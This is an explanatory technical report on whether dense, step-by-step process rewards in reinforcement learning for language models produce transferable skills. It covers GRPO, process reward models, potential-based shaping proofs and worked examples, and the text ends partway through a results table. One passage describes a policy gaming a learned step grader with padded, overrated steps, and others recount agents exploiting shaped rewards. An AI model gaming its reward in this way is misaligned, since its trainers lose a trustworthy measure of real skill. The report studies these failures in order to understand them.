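# Do Dense Step-by-Step Rewards Teach Skills That Transfer?

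## Step rewards, outcome rewards and what counts as transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. They can score only the outcome of an attempt, such as whether the answer is right, or also score the steps along the way. Step scores carry more information and can help a model that almost never reaches a right answer, but someone has to decide what a good step looks like. The concern is that a model rewarded step by step may learn one particular way of dividing a task into steps, then fail on problems that need a different one.

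### States, policies and returns

At each moment the system is in a state, meaning whatever information bears on its next choice. It takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and arrives in a new state. The policy is the rule by which it picks actions, here usually a neural network that assigns each possible action a probability. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less:

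G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and near 1 distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that relays wireless signals. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a high reward now, but the battery is low, and leaving to recharge may bring a higher return over the whole mission.

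Written reasoning fits the same scheme. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as one action and the problem plus the lines written so far as the state.

Many of the experiments on step rewards use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer gets a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. If one answer out of four is right, its advantage is about 1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6.

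*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this arrangement. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. And when a solution sets the problem up correctly but makes an error in its last line, training lowers the probability of the correct lines as well as the wrong one.

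*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for step rewards. A grader scores every step of every answer, the method normalizes those scores across the group of sampled answers, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. This version and the one for outcome rewards are more similar than they look, because outcome scores alone also give separate credit to a stretch of text that several sampled answers share, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves. For example, an opening gains credit if most of the answers that begin with it score well.

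### One word problem, scored three ways

A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? The usual solution has three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 18, then 18 ÷ 6 = 3.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, 3. A process reward depends on the steps, which can be scored in more than one way. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares each of the model's calculations with those in a known correct solution (a reference trace) and sets the reward to the share that match. Human graders can instead judge whether each step is valid. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that must be undone to reach the right answer.

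The choice matters when someone solves the problem differently, for example by counting in bags from the start. Each tray fills 2 bags, so four trays fill 8. The 30 rolls sold would have filled 5, which leaves 8 − 5 = 3 bags.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Share of steps matching the reference | Share of steps that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, then 18, then 3 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 2, then 8, then 5, then 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
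| 48, then 18, then 2 (a slip in the division) | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Grading steps by how well they match the reference ranks the wrong answer above the correct but unusual one, while checking whether the steps are valid does not. So the worry about decomposition applies more to some process rewards than to others, depending on what the grader compares the steps with.

### Density and process checking are separate properties

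A dense reward gives graded or frequent credit before full success, while a process reward depends on the intermediate steps. Singh and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, but they are better kept separate because a reward can, at least in principle, have either property, both or neither.

| | Depends only on the result | Depends on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | Credit for a correct final answer | Credit only when every line of a derivation is correct |
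| **Dense** | Share of a program's tests passed | Share of a solution's steps judged correct |

Code provides the clearest example of a dense reward that doesn't check the process. In some of its training, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a program for the fraction of tests it passes, whereas the standard reward is all or nothing. It does this because the starting model never solved one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, so an all-or-nothing reward gave GRPO no signal to learn from (the zero-advantage problem). The fraction of tests passed does provide a signal, and it places no condition on how the program is organized. If such a reward helps, the improvement should be credited to density and doesn't support grading steps.

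Even very sparse feedback can tie a student to one decomposition, as when a strict examiner gives a single mark, and only for a derivation in the approved form. The danger in the original worry therefore seems to come mostly from process checking. But a set of tests can also favor one design, for instance if a program that handles only the easy cases earns most of the credit.

### Kinds of transfer

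Transfer means success on problems that differ from the training problems in a stated way. The difference has to be stated because the results depend heavily on it. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built matched sets of training and test problems for three kinds of difference.

The test problems can be more complex than the training problems while still requiring the same method. For example, a model trained to count rectangles inside an octagon is tested on a twelve-sided figure.

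Test problems can require a new combination of skills. For example, a model might be trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, to factor polynomials, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

Test problems can also need a different method from the training problems. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, and the natural approach is to go through the cases by the number of c's. The test problem asks for words of length n from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Going through cases is impractical for large n, but one can quickly get the answer by counting all 3ⁿ strings and subtracting the 3 that use only one letter. A grader that rewards each completed case would give this solution no step rewards.

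A fourth kind of transfer is to a new surface setting, where the story or notation changes but the solution stays the same. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of automatically generated puzzles, has options for changing surface features such as variable names, number formats and the framing of the problem.

Models trained with GRPO do much better on some of these kinds of transfer than on others. In the OMEGA experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a thousand problems per setting. Its accuracy on logic-grid puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 at a higher one; in geometry the gains were 31 and 8. The model mostly failed to combine skills it had learned separately. On problems that needed a new method, its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. A program can compute the answers to these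 problems, so training on them needs no step grader. A step-rewarded model that fails to find a new method may therefore be failing for reasons unrelated to its step rewards.

Stojanovski and colleagues report more encouraging results for outcome rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic puzzles, giving 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. This is transfer across subjects rather than across methods. Because the geometry score started at 1%, part of that gain may also have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

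### The grader and the policy can transfer separately

Step scores can come from a trained grader, called a process reward model (PRM). The grader and the policy that learned from it may each succeed or fail on new problems, but evidence about one is often offered as evidence about the other.

A grader can meet two sorts of unfamiliar material, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The questions may be harder than those it learned from, or the steps may come from a different model with different habits. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) turns a similar split into an equation. Let the "chance" of a partial solution be the probability that a given policy will finish it correctly, let A be the policy that produced the grader's training data, and let B be the policy now in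 use. Then

grader's score − chance under B = (grader's score − chance under A) + (chance under A − chance under B)

The first bracket is the grader's own error, which grew on unfamiliar problems in the experiments. The second is a mismatch that would remain even if the grader judged A's work perfectly. The policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so B drifts away from A. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this by repeatedly retraining the grader on fresh samples from the current policy.

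Opinions differ on how well step graders work outside the field they were trained on. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates them below outcome graders in this respect because the size and nature of a step depend on the field. A line of algebra, for example, is not much like a line in the record of a running program. However, *RL of Thoughts* (2025) reports that scores from a grader trained mostly on mathematics still tracked correctness on science and commonsense questions. Both can be true, since those questions, like mathematics problems, have answers in short written steps.

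Neither finding establishes what the policy learns. The policy works without the grader after training, so its skills may transfer more or less widely than the grader's judgments do. For example, a grader that is useless outside arithmetic may still have taught habits that carry over to other tasks. How widely the grader works matters directly only when it stays in use, for example to pick the best of many sampled answers.

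### How step rewards could tie a skill to one decomposition

The simplest possibility is that the step reward changes which policy is best. Palandye and colleagues weight the reward for matching steps by λ and the reward for the final answer by 1 − λ. In the bakery problem, the usual solution earns 1 at every λ. The correct solution that counts in bags earns 1 − 0.75λ, so it earns less than the usual solution whenever λ > 0, and less than the solution with the wrong answer when λ is above about 0.7. At λ = 0.9, one of the weights they tried, the bag solution earns 0.33 and the wrong one earns 0.60. Under GRPO, a below-average score means a negative advantage, so training would suppress the unconventional solution in a group with enough conventional ones. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

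The grader's mistakes can also lead to gains that don't transfer. A learned grader only estimates step quality, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking among the weaknesses of such graders. A policy that finds text the grader overrates will produce more of it. Padding could be one example. When normalized step scores are added up, as in the *DeepSeekMath* version, extra easy steps with above-average scores raise the total. The model then learns to write steps in a style that suits this grader, and there is no reason to expect that style to help elsewhere.

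Step rewards can also narrow a model when they leave the best policy unchanged and the grader makes no errors, and this route is the hardest to detect. Many policies can earn full marks on the training problems but differ on other problems, and step rewards influence which of them training reaches. If early updates favor one decomposition, the model samples the others less and less, and GRPO cannot reinforce an approach that no longer appears in the group of sampled answers. Outcome rewards can narrow a model too. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the most common answer right more often but did not raise pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It concluded that training had mostly made existing correct answers more frequent. To attribute narrowing to step rewards, one therefore has to show that a step-rewarded model is narrower than a model trained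 on outcomes.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains two copies of the same model on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and changes only the reward. The comparison by Palandye and colleagues comes close. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, using identical GRPO settings. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.7% correct answers, and rewarding only the answer gave 53.8%. This is a real advantage for step rewards, but the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the skills transfer.

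Equal numbers of updates can require very different amounts of computation. Singh and colleagues studied a step reward that estimates how promising a partial solution is by having the model complete it several times. After equal numbers of updates, the step reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO, but these trial completions made up 91% of all the text the model generated. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, training ran for 50 updates with the step reward and 584 with plain GRPO, and the step reward ended 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. Matching steps against a reference takes almost no computation by comparison, so the correction for computation is large for some step rewards and negligible for others.

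Both models should then face the same final test of whether the answer is right or the program works. A model trained on step scores will tend to do well on step scores. Uesato and colleagues therefore report two numbers, the share of final answers that are wrong and the share of right answers that rest on at least one wrong step. The second is useful, particularly in teaching, but it doesn't measure transfer. To find out whether checking the process caused any improvement, it would help to add a third copy whose reward is dense but doesn't depend on the steps.

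Finally, the test problems have to require a different decomposition from the one the reward favored. In the OMEGA pairs that need a new method, the training and test problems come from the same family, but the familiar tactic fails or becomes impossibly long on the test problems. These pairs also show a practical difficulty, since the comparison cannot distinguish the two models if both score near zero. The problems must be different enough that a fixed routine fails, but easy enough that a model without one sometimes succeeds.

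## Bonuses for subgoals and the potential-based shaping theorem

Reinforcement learning researchers rewarded intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, long before anyone applied the method to language models. Much of this work used small simulated worlds, where researchers can calculate the best policy exactly and see how a bonus affects it. The work led to a theorem that identifies which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged in every task. Even those bonuses can influence which of several equally good policies an agent learns, which matters when the agent later faces a different problem.

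### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. It had to stay balanced and, in a harder version of the task, also reach a goal 1,000 meters away.

The program learned to balance from a very sparse signal, a punishment given only when the bicycle fell over. Randløv (1998) describes it in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each moment, the program received measurements of the bicycle's lean and of the handlebars' position and speed, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. It could stay upright for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls, on average over 40 training runs.

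Randløv and Alstrøm also added a reward for progress towards the goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the early version rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. On each lap it collected reward while it faced the goal and was not penalized while it faced the other way, so circling was a good policy under that reward.

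Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against such bonuses in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. In their chess example, a designer should reward a program for winning, not for subgoals such as capturing pieces or controlling the center of the board, because the program might find a way to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Hahsler, in *Reward Engineering*, a set of lecture slides based partly on the textbook, adds that extra rewards can build in wrong assumptions about the best behavior.

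Randløv recounts how Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon program by having it play more than a million games against itself. The program came to play one opening position differently from human experts, and a later analysis of the probabilities showed that its choice was better. A bonus for playing the experts' opening would have discouraged the better choice.

However, an agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing about it until it gets there by chance, and in a large world that may take impractically long. Designers therefore wanted to know which bonuses they could add safely.

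### The theorem and its converse

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this question. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this bonus to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's discount on later rewards. The theorem is that a policy is best with the bonus exactly when it is best without it. This holds for any potentials, even poorly chosen ones.

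The proof comes from adding up the bonuses. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, all that remains is

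−Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The last term is zero if the attempt ends in a state with potential zero. If the attempt never ends, the term shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Klassen presents a different proof, based on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. It lowers the return of any fixed policy from s by Φ(s) too, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

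Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the potentials are badly wrong. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's estimate of an agent's progress as the potential. They checked the theorem in a three-state world where the largest ordinary reward was 1. One set of deliberately misleading potentials, 10 to 20 times as large as that reward, lowered the value of the best policy from 0.9 to −5.05, but the same policy remained best.

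Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a bonus does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy earn the most reward. For example, suppose a bonus yields a net gain each time the agent completes some loop of states. In a task that contains this loop and offers only small rewards elsewhere, the agent earns the most by repeating the loop forever. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of this kind.

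The converse applies to bonuses that must be safe in every task. In a single task, other bonuses can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a bonus can preserve the best policies even if the total bonus an agent collects depends on its actions. But a designer must know a lot about the task to recognize such a bonus, and people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the solution.

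### A bonus for entering a room

A small example shows the difference between an ordinary bonus and a potential-based one. An agent starts at S and can walk to a room K. From K it can go on to the goal G or back to S. Entering G earns 10 and ends the attempt. The discount is 0.9, so without a bonus the direct route from S through K to G is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

With a bonus of 3 for each entry to K, the direct route is worth 3 + 9 = 12. But the agent can shuttle between S and K forever and collect 3 on every second step. Each lap takes two steps, so each bonus counts for 0.81 times the previous one, and the total is 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8. This is more than 12, so the best policy is now to shuttle forever and never reach the goal.

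Suppose instead that K has potential 3 and the other states have potential 0. The step into K earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the step back to S earns −3. After discounting, a full lap earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. On the direct route, the step from K to G earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the route is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as without a bonus.

| | Going straight to G | Shuttling between S and K |
|---|---|---|
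| No bonus | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 for each entry to K | 12 | about 15.8 |
| Potential of 3 at K | 9 | 0 |

A smaller bonus may do no harm. With a bonus of 2, the direct route is worth 11 and shuttling is worth about 10.5, so the agent should still go to G. If the discount is 0.95 instead, the direct route is worth only 11.5 and shuttling is worth about 20.5. The safe size of an ordinary bonus therefore depends on details, such as the discount, that are unrelated to the subgoal.

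A more common remedy is to reward each subgoal only once. Hahsler suggests small one-time rewards for milestones such as picking up a key or opening a door, and describes them as a simplified version of potential-based shaping. These rewards stop the agent from shuttling back and forth. But the agent keeps a one-time bonus, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the bonuses it has given by the end of the attempt, so one-time bonuses can change which route is best.

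For example, suppose there are two ways to G. One takes two steps and avoids K, so it is worth 9. The other passes through K and takes three steps, so it is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A one-time bonus of 3 at K raises the longer route to 11.1, which makes it the better choice. A milestone bonus can therefore favor one decomposition over a better one even when the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. A designer can instead reward the visit through a potential, by recording in the state whether the agent has been to K and giving every state from K onward a potential of 3 until the attempt ends. The agent then earns 2.7 on entering K, loses 0.3 on the next step (0.9 × 3 − 3) and loses 3 on the last one. The longer route is again worth 2.7 − 0.27 + 0.81 × 7 = 8.1, so the shorter route remains better.

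Ng and colleagues tested potentials for subgoals in a grid where an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. Klassen gives the potential as −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The potential rises by t/5 with each flag. The agent learned much faster with this potential than without it. But the order of the flags was part of the task, so every successful policy had to divide the task in the same way, and the experiment could not show whether shaping favors one division over another.

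### What the theorem leaves open

Adding a second room, L, to the first example shows how shaping can favor one division. The agent can now go from S to G in two steps through either K, which has potential 3, or L, which has potential 0. Both routes have a discounted return of 9, so both are optimal, just as they would be without shaping. But the rewards come at different times. The route through K gives 2.7 on the first move and 7 on the second, while the route through L gives 0 and then 10.

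Many learning methods respond to this difference. Q-learning, one of the oldest, estimates the Q-value of each action. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at zero, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. For simplicity, suppose also that the only way out of K or L leads to G.

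If this learner goes through K on its first attempt, its estimate for that move becomes positive immediately, and it never tries L again. If it goes through L first, the move from S has earned nothing yet, so the tie remains and the learner may still choose K on the second attempt. It settles on L only if its first two attempts both go through L, because by then the reward at G has started to count towards the first move. The learner therefore settles on K in three runs out of four, compared with half of runs without shaping.

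Now suppose that each route takes practice to learn and that K closes after training. An agent that mastered only the route through K will fail, although its policy was optimal in the original task. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies in the training task. It doesn't cover which of them an agent learns or how that policy will do in another task.

Shaping causes only part of the failure in this example. The unshaped learner also masters only one route, and it fails in half the runs when K closes. Shaping raises that to three quarters. If L closes instead, the unshaped learner again fails in half the runs, but the shaped learner fails in only a quarter. The bonus leaves the learner as narrow as before but makes more runs learn the route through the designer's subgoal, which hurts if the new problems block that subgoal and helps if they block other routes.

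The result also depends on the learning method, because the bias comes from learning on partial returns while exploring too little. A learner that sometimes explores at random will eventually estimate both routes at 9 and can then switch to L when K closes. A learner that credits every action with the complete return at the end of each attempt assigns 9 to both first moves from the start, so the early reward at K has no effect on it.

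### Shaping works like a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this behavior by comparing two Q-learners. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with an estimate that is higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The paper proves that if both learners go through the same experiences, their estimates change by exactly the same amounts.

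The proof compares the two learners one update at a time. Q-learning changes an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The learner with bonuses has the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in its reward. The learner with the head start has the same γΦ(s′) in its discounted estimate for the next state and the same −Φ(s) from subtracting its current estimate. The errors are therefore equal on the first update, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount, and the same argument applies to every later update.

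Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. The two learners therefore also act alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all standard methods do. In the two-room example, a starting estimate of 3 for the action at K has the same effect as the bonus. The first move into K then pulls the estimate for that move towards 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

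On this view, potential-based shaping works like giving the agent initial value estimates, which enough experience will correct. If the agent stops exploring early, those initial estimates may determine what it learns. Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, but he leaves open what happens when the estimates depend on each other, as they do in a neural network.

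Poor initial estimates can also make learning very slow. Wiewiora points to earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the world. Sufficiently high initial estimates avoid this in worlds without randomness, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

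Even with an ideal potential, how fast an agent learns can depend on its initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential of each square in a 25-by-25 grid to its true value under the best policy. The best action then always earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so a learner could in principle find the best action from its immediate reward alone. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or at −1.

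The two failures had different causes. With a start at 1, every action looked worse after the agent had tried it, so the agent kept trying all of them. With a start at −1, even a poor action looked better after one try than the untried ones, so the agent repeated whatever it had happened to do first. In the second failure, the agent committed early to one way of doing the task, even though it had perfect information about progress.

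Müller and Kudenko also show that a fine-grained potential can penalize small steps forward. If the current state has potential 3 and the next has 3.2, the bonus at a discount of 0.9 is 0.9 × 3.2 − 3 = −0.12. Adding a suitable constant to the potentials can help, but the constant cannot apply to states where an attempt ends, so it can distort the incentive to finish. These effects change what the agent tries first without changing the best policy.

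### Conditions on the potential

The cancellation in the proof is complete only if no potential remains at the end of the attempt. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that, in tasks that end after a finite number of steps, every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Suppose the room example has a dead end next to S that ends the attempt, and the designer gives it a potential of 12. Walking into it earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 9 for reaching the goal. The agent keeps the bonus because no later step takes it back. Müller and Kudenko point out that the same condition applies when a time limit cuts off a training run.

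This leftover appears in the numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues. With a potential of 1 in every state, complete cancellation would give the best policy a value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but they report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the potential of the final state, discounted over two steps. The best policy was still the best in this small world, but the theorem guarantees that only when the leftover is zero or the same for every policy.

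Designers may also want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies stay the same even if the potential changes over time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues seem to disagree in *Length Value Model* (2026). They suggest shaping a language model's training with a prediction of how much text remains, but caution that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the prediction changes together with the policy.

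The two positions are compatible. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, as Zhang and colleagues note. Devlin and Kudenko's extension allows the potential to change, but when the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose K has potential 3 when the agent enters and an update lowers it to 1 before the agent returns to S. If the program subtracts 3, the lap earns nothing. If it subtracts the new value, the lap earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and shuttling can again increase the agent's total reward. Even when the program subtracts the right value, the agent has to learn from rewards that keep changing. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training the predictor first and then freezing it, which is simpler and more stable.

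Other extensions proved less safe than they looked. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, another group showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Wiewiora's equivalence is also narrower than the invariance result, because it does not hold for potentials that change during training.

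### Rewards that absorb the training environment

If K closes and the agent keeps training with the same potential, the theorem still holds because it applies to any layout of rooms. The best policy is now to go through L, and the shaping does not change that. This requires the program to calculate the bonus from the state the agent actually reaches. A reward based on action outcomes recorded in training before K closed can be wrong.

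Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine analyzed this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. Since potential-based shaping leaves the best behavior unchanged, we cannot tell from demonstrations of that behavior whether the underlying reward contains shaping terms, so a learned reward may contain some. If the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, any shaping terms in it include an assumption about where each action leads.

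In the room example, suppose turning left at S leads to K. A reward of this type would store the shaping bonus as "turning left at S earns 2.7." Now someone locks the door to K, so an agent that turns left stays at S. The original formula gives 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for this useless action, but the stored reward still gives 2.7. An agent that pushes against the locked door forever collects 2.7/(1 − 0.9) = 27, far more than the 9 it would get by going through L. A new agent trained on the stored reward therefore fails, even though the same reward produced optimal behavior before the door was locked.

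Fu and colleagues address this problem by making the learned reward depend only on the state. They proved that such a reward still leads to the best policy when the effects of actions change, provided the true reward also depends only on the state and the training environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. To test the method, they learned rewards in a maze and on a simulated four-legged robot, then moved a barrier in the maze and disabled two of the robot's legs. New policies trained in the changed environments succeeded with the state-only rewards but not with rewards that also depended on actions.

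This failure differs from the narrow learning in the two-room example, where the reward remained correct but the policy had too little practice with L. Even unlimited practice doesn't help here, because the reward now favors the wrong behavior. The distinction matters for any step reward that stays in use when training moves to new problems.

### Sparse and shaped rewards in robots and games

Experiments with robots and games mostly measure how quickly agents learn the task they train on. Shaping works better in some of these experiments and sparse rewards in others, depending largely on what the experimenters do with the original reward.

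The best-known result in favor of sparse rewards comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017). A simulated robot arm had to push, slide or lift an object to a target position, and the reward indicated only whether the object was close enough to the target. Random movements almost never succeeded, so the method stored failed attempts and replayed them as if the object's final position had been the target, which turned them into successful examples. The arm learned all three tasks this way.

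Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance between object and target, but none of those they tested led to success on any of the tasks. They suggested that the agent was optimizing something different from the condition for success, and that an agent that loses reward for moving an object in the wrong direction may learn not to touch it. These rewards replaced the success signal, whereas the shaping theorem concerns bonuses added to it, so the experiment is stronger evidence against poorly chosen dense rewards than against potential-based shaping.

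*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk with two versions of the same shaping terms. One version rewarded the robot at every step for how good its current state was, and the other rewarded only improvement, as the theorem requires. The robot learned only marginally faster with the second, potential-based version. The main advantage of that version was that training was less sensitive to the weights on the shaping terms.

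In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use models to produce the potential. They show a small vision-language model two images of a simulated scene and a description of the goal, then ask which image is closer to the goal. They use many such judgments to train a second model that scores single images, and its score becomes the potential. The agent still receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, plus the shaping bonus.

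The conditions on the potential determine the details of the method. Terminal states have a potential of zero, and all other potentials stay below 0.9. The final step earns 1 minus the potential of the state before it, and this reward has to stay positive to encourage the learner to finish. When the scoring model improves, the program recalculates the bonuses of all stored experiences so that both terms of each bonus use the same version of the potential. Müller and Kudenko found that agents needed fewer interactions to learn in two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, even though the small model often judged the images wrongly. If the score had served as the reward itself, its errors could have changed the agent's goal.

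Language models can also suggest subgoals, but they often make errors. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model to plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and compared its plans with their own handwritten subgoals. On average, the plans covered 55% of those subgoals and contained about five extra ones each. The scoring counted shared words, so some mismatches may only reflect different phrasing. Still, an ordinary bonus for every suggested subgoal would reward the agent for many unnecessary actions, while a potential based on the same plan could at worst slow its learning. In a small training run, the program that checked whether the agent had completed a subgoal failed to recognize the wording of the plans, so the agent did not receive the bonuses, a problem the theorem does not prevent.

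In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on points alone leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent makes almost no progress. The first points come from picking up a key in the opening room, which takes a long and exact sequence of moves to reach. A common solution is random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that look unfamiliar. This bonus is not potential-based, and it has a known side effect that researchers call "dancing with skulls", in which agents seek out deadly obstacles because risky situations continue to look new.

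Forbes and colleagues compared this exploration bonus with several methods that convert it into a form that preserves the best policies. One method gives the agent the bonus during the game and subtracts all of it on the last step. Another gradually reduces the bonus to zero over training. None of these methods did better than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

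One reason may be that a later deduction must be larger than the early bonus it cancels, to make up for the discounting in between. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 given a thousand steps before the end requires a final deduction of about 23,000. The discounted total is correct, but an agent would have great difficulty learning from such a large deduction.

Forbes and colleagues' own method intervenes less. It estimates the value of each action with and without the exploration bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. It did outperform the plain bonus in the same game. However, it relies on the agent's own value estimates, so the bonus can still change which action is best when those estimates are wrong.

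## Mathematics solutions graded step by step by people

Potential-based shaping requires a number for how promising each state is. No one has a formula for that number when the state is a half-finished mathematics solution, so researchers asked people to read solutions and mark the steps. DeepMind published a comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on answers in 2022, and OpenAI published a much larger one in 2023. Both mainly compared how the two kinds of feedback affect models' accuracy and the reliability of their reasoning, but each also included a small test on unfamiliar problems.

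### DeepMind's experiment with grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the word problems in GSM8K. To give feedback on outcomes, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. To give feedback on the process, they trained the model to imitate the step-by-step solutions people had written for the dataset.

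They also trained two graders. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from final answers alone to predict whether a solution would reach the correct one. The process reward model (PRM), which grades each step, started as a copy of the ORM and then learned from people's marks on 1,560 solutions. Either grader could help choose among 96 sampled answers or guide further training. In training with the PRM, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. The model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

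| Training | Method of choosing among 96 answers | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
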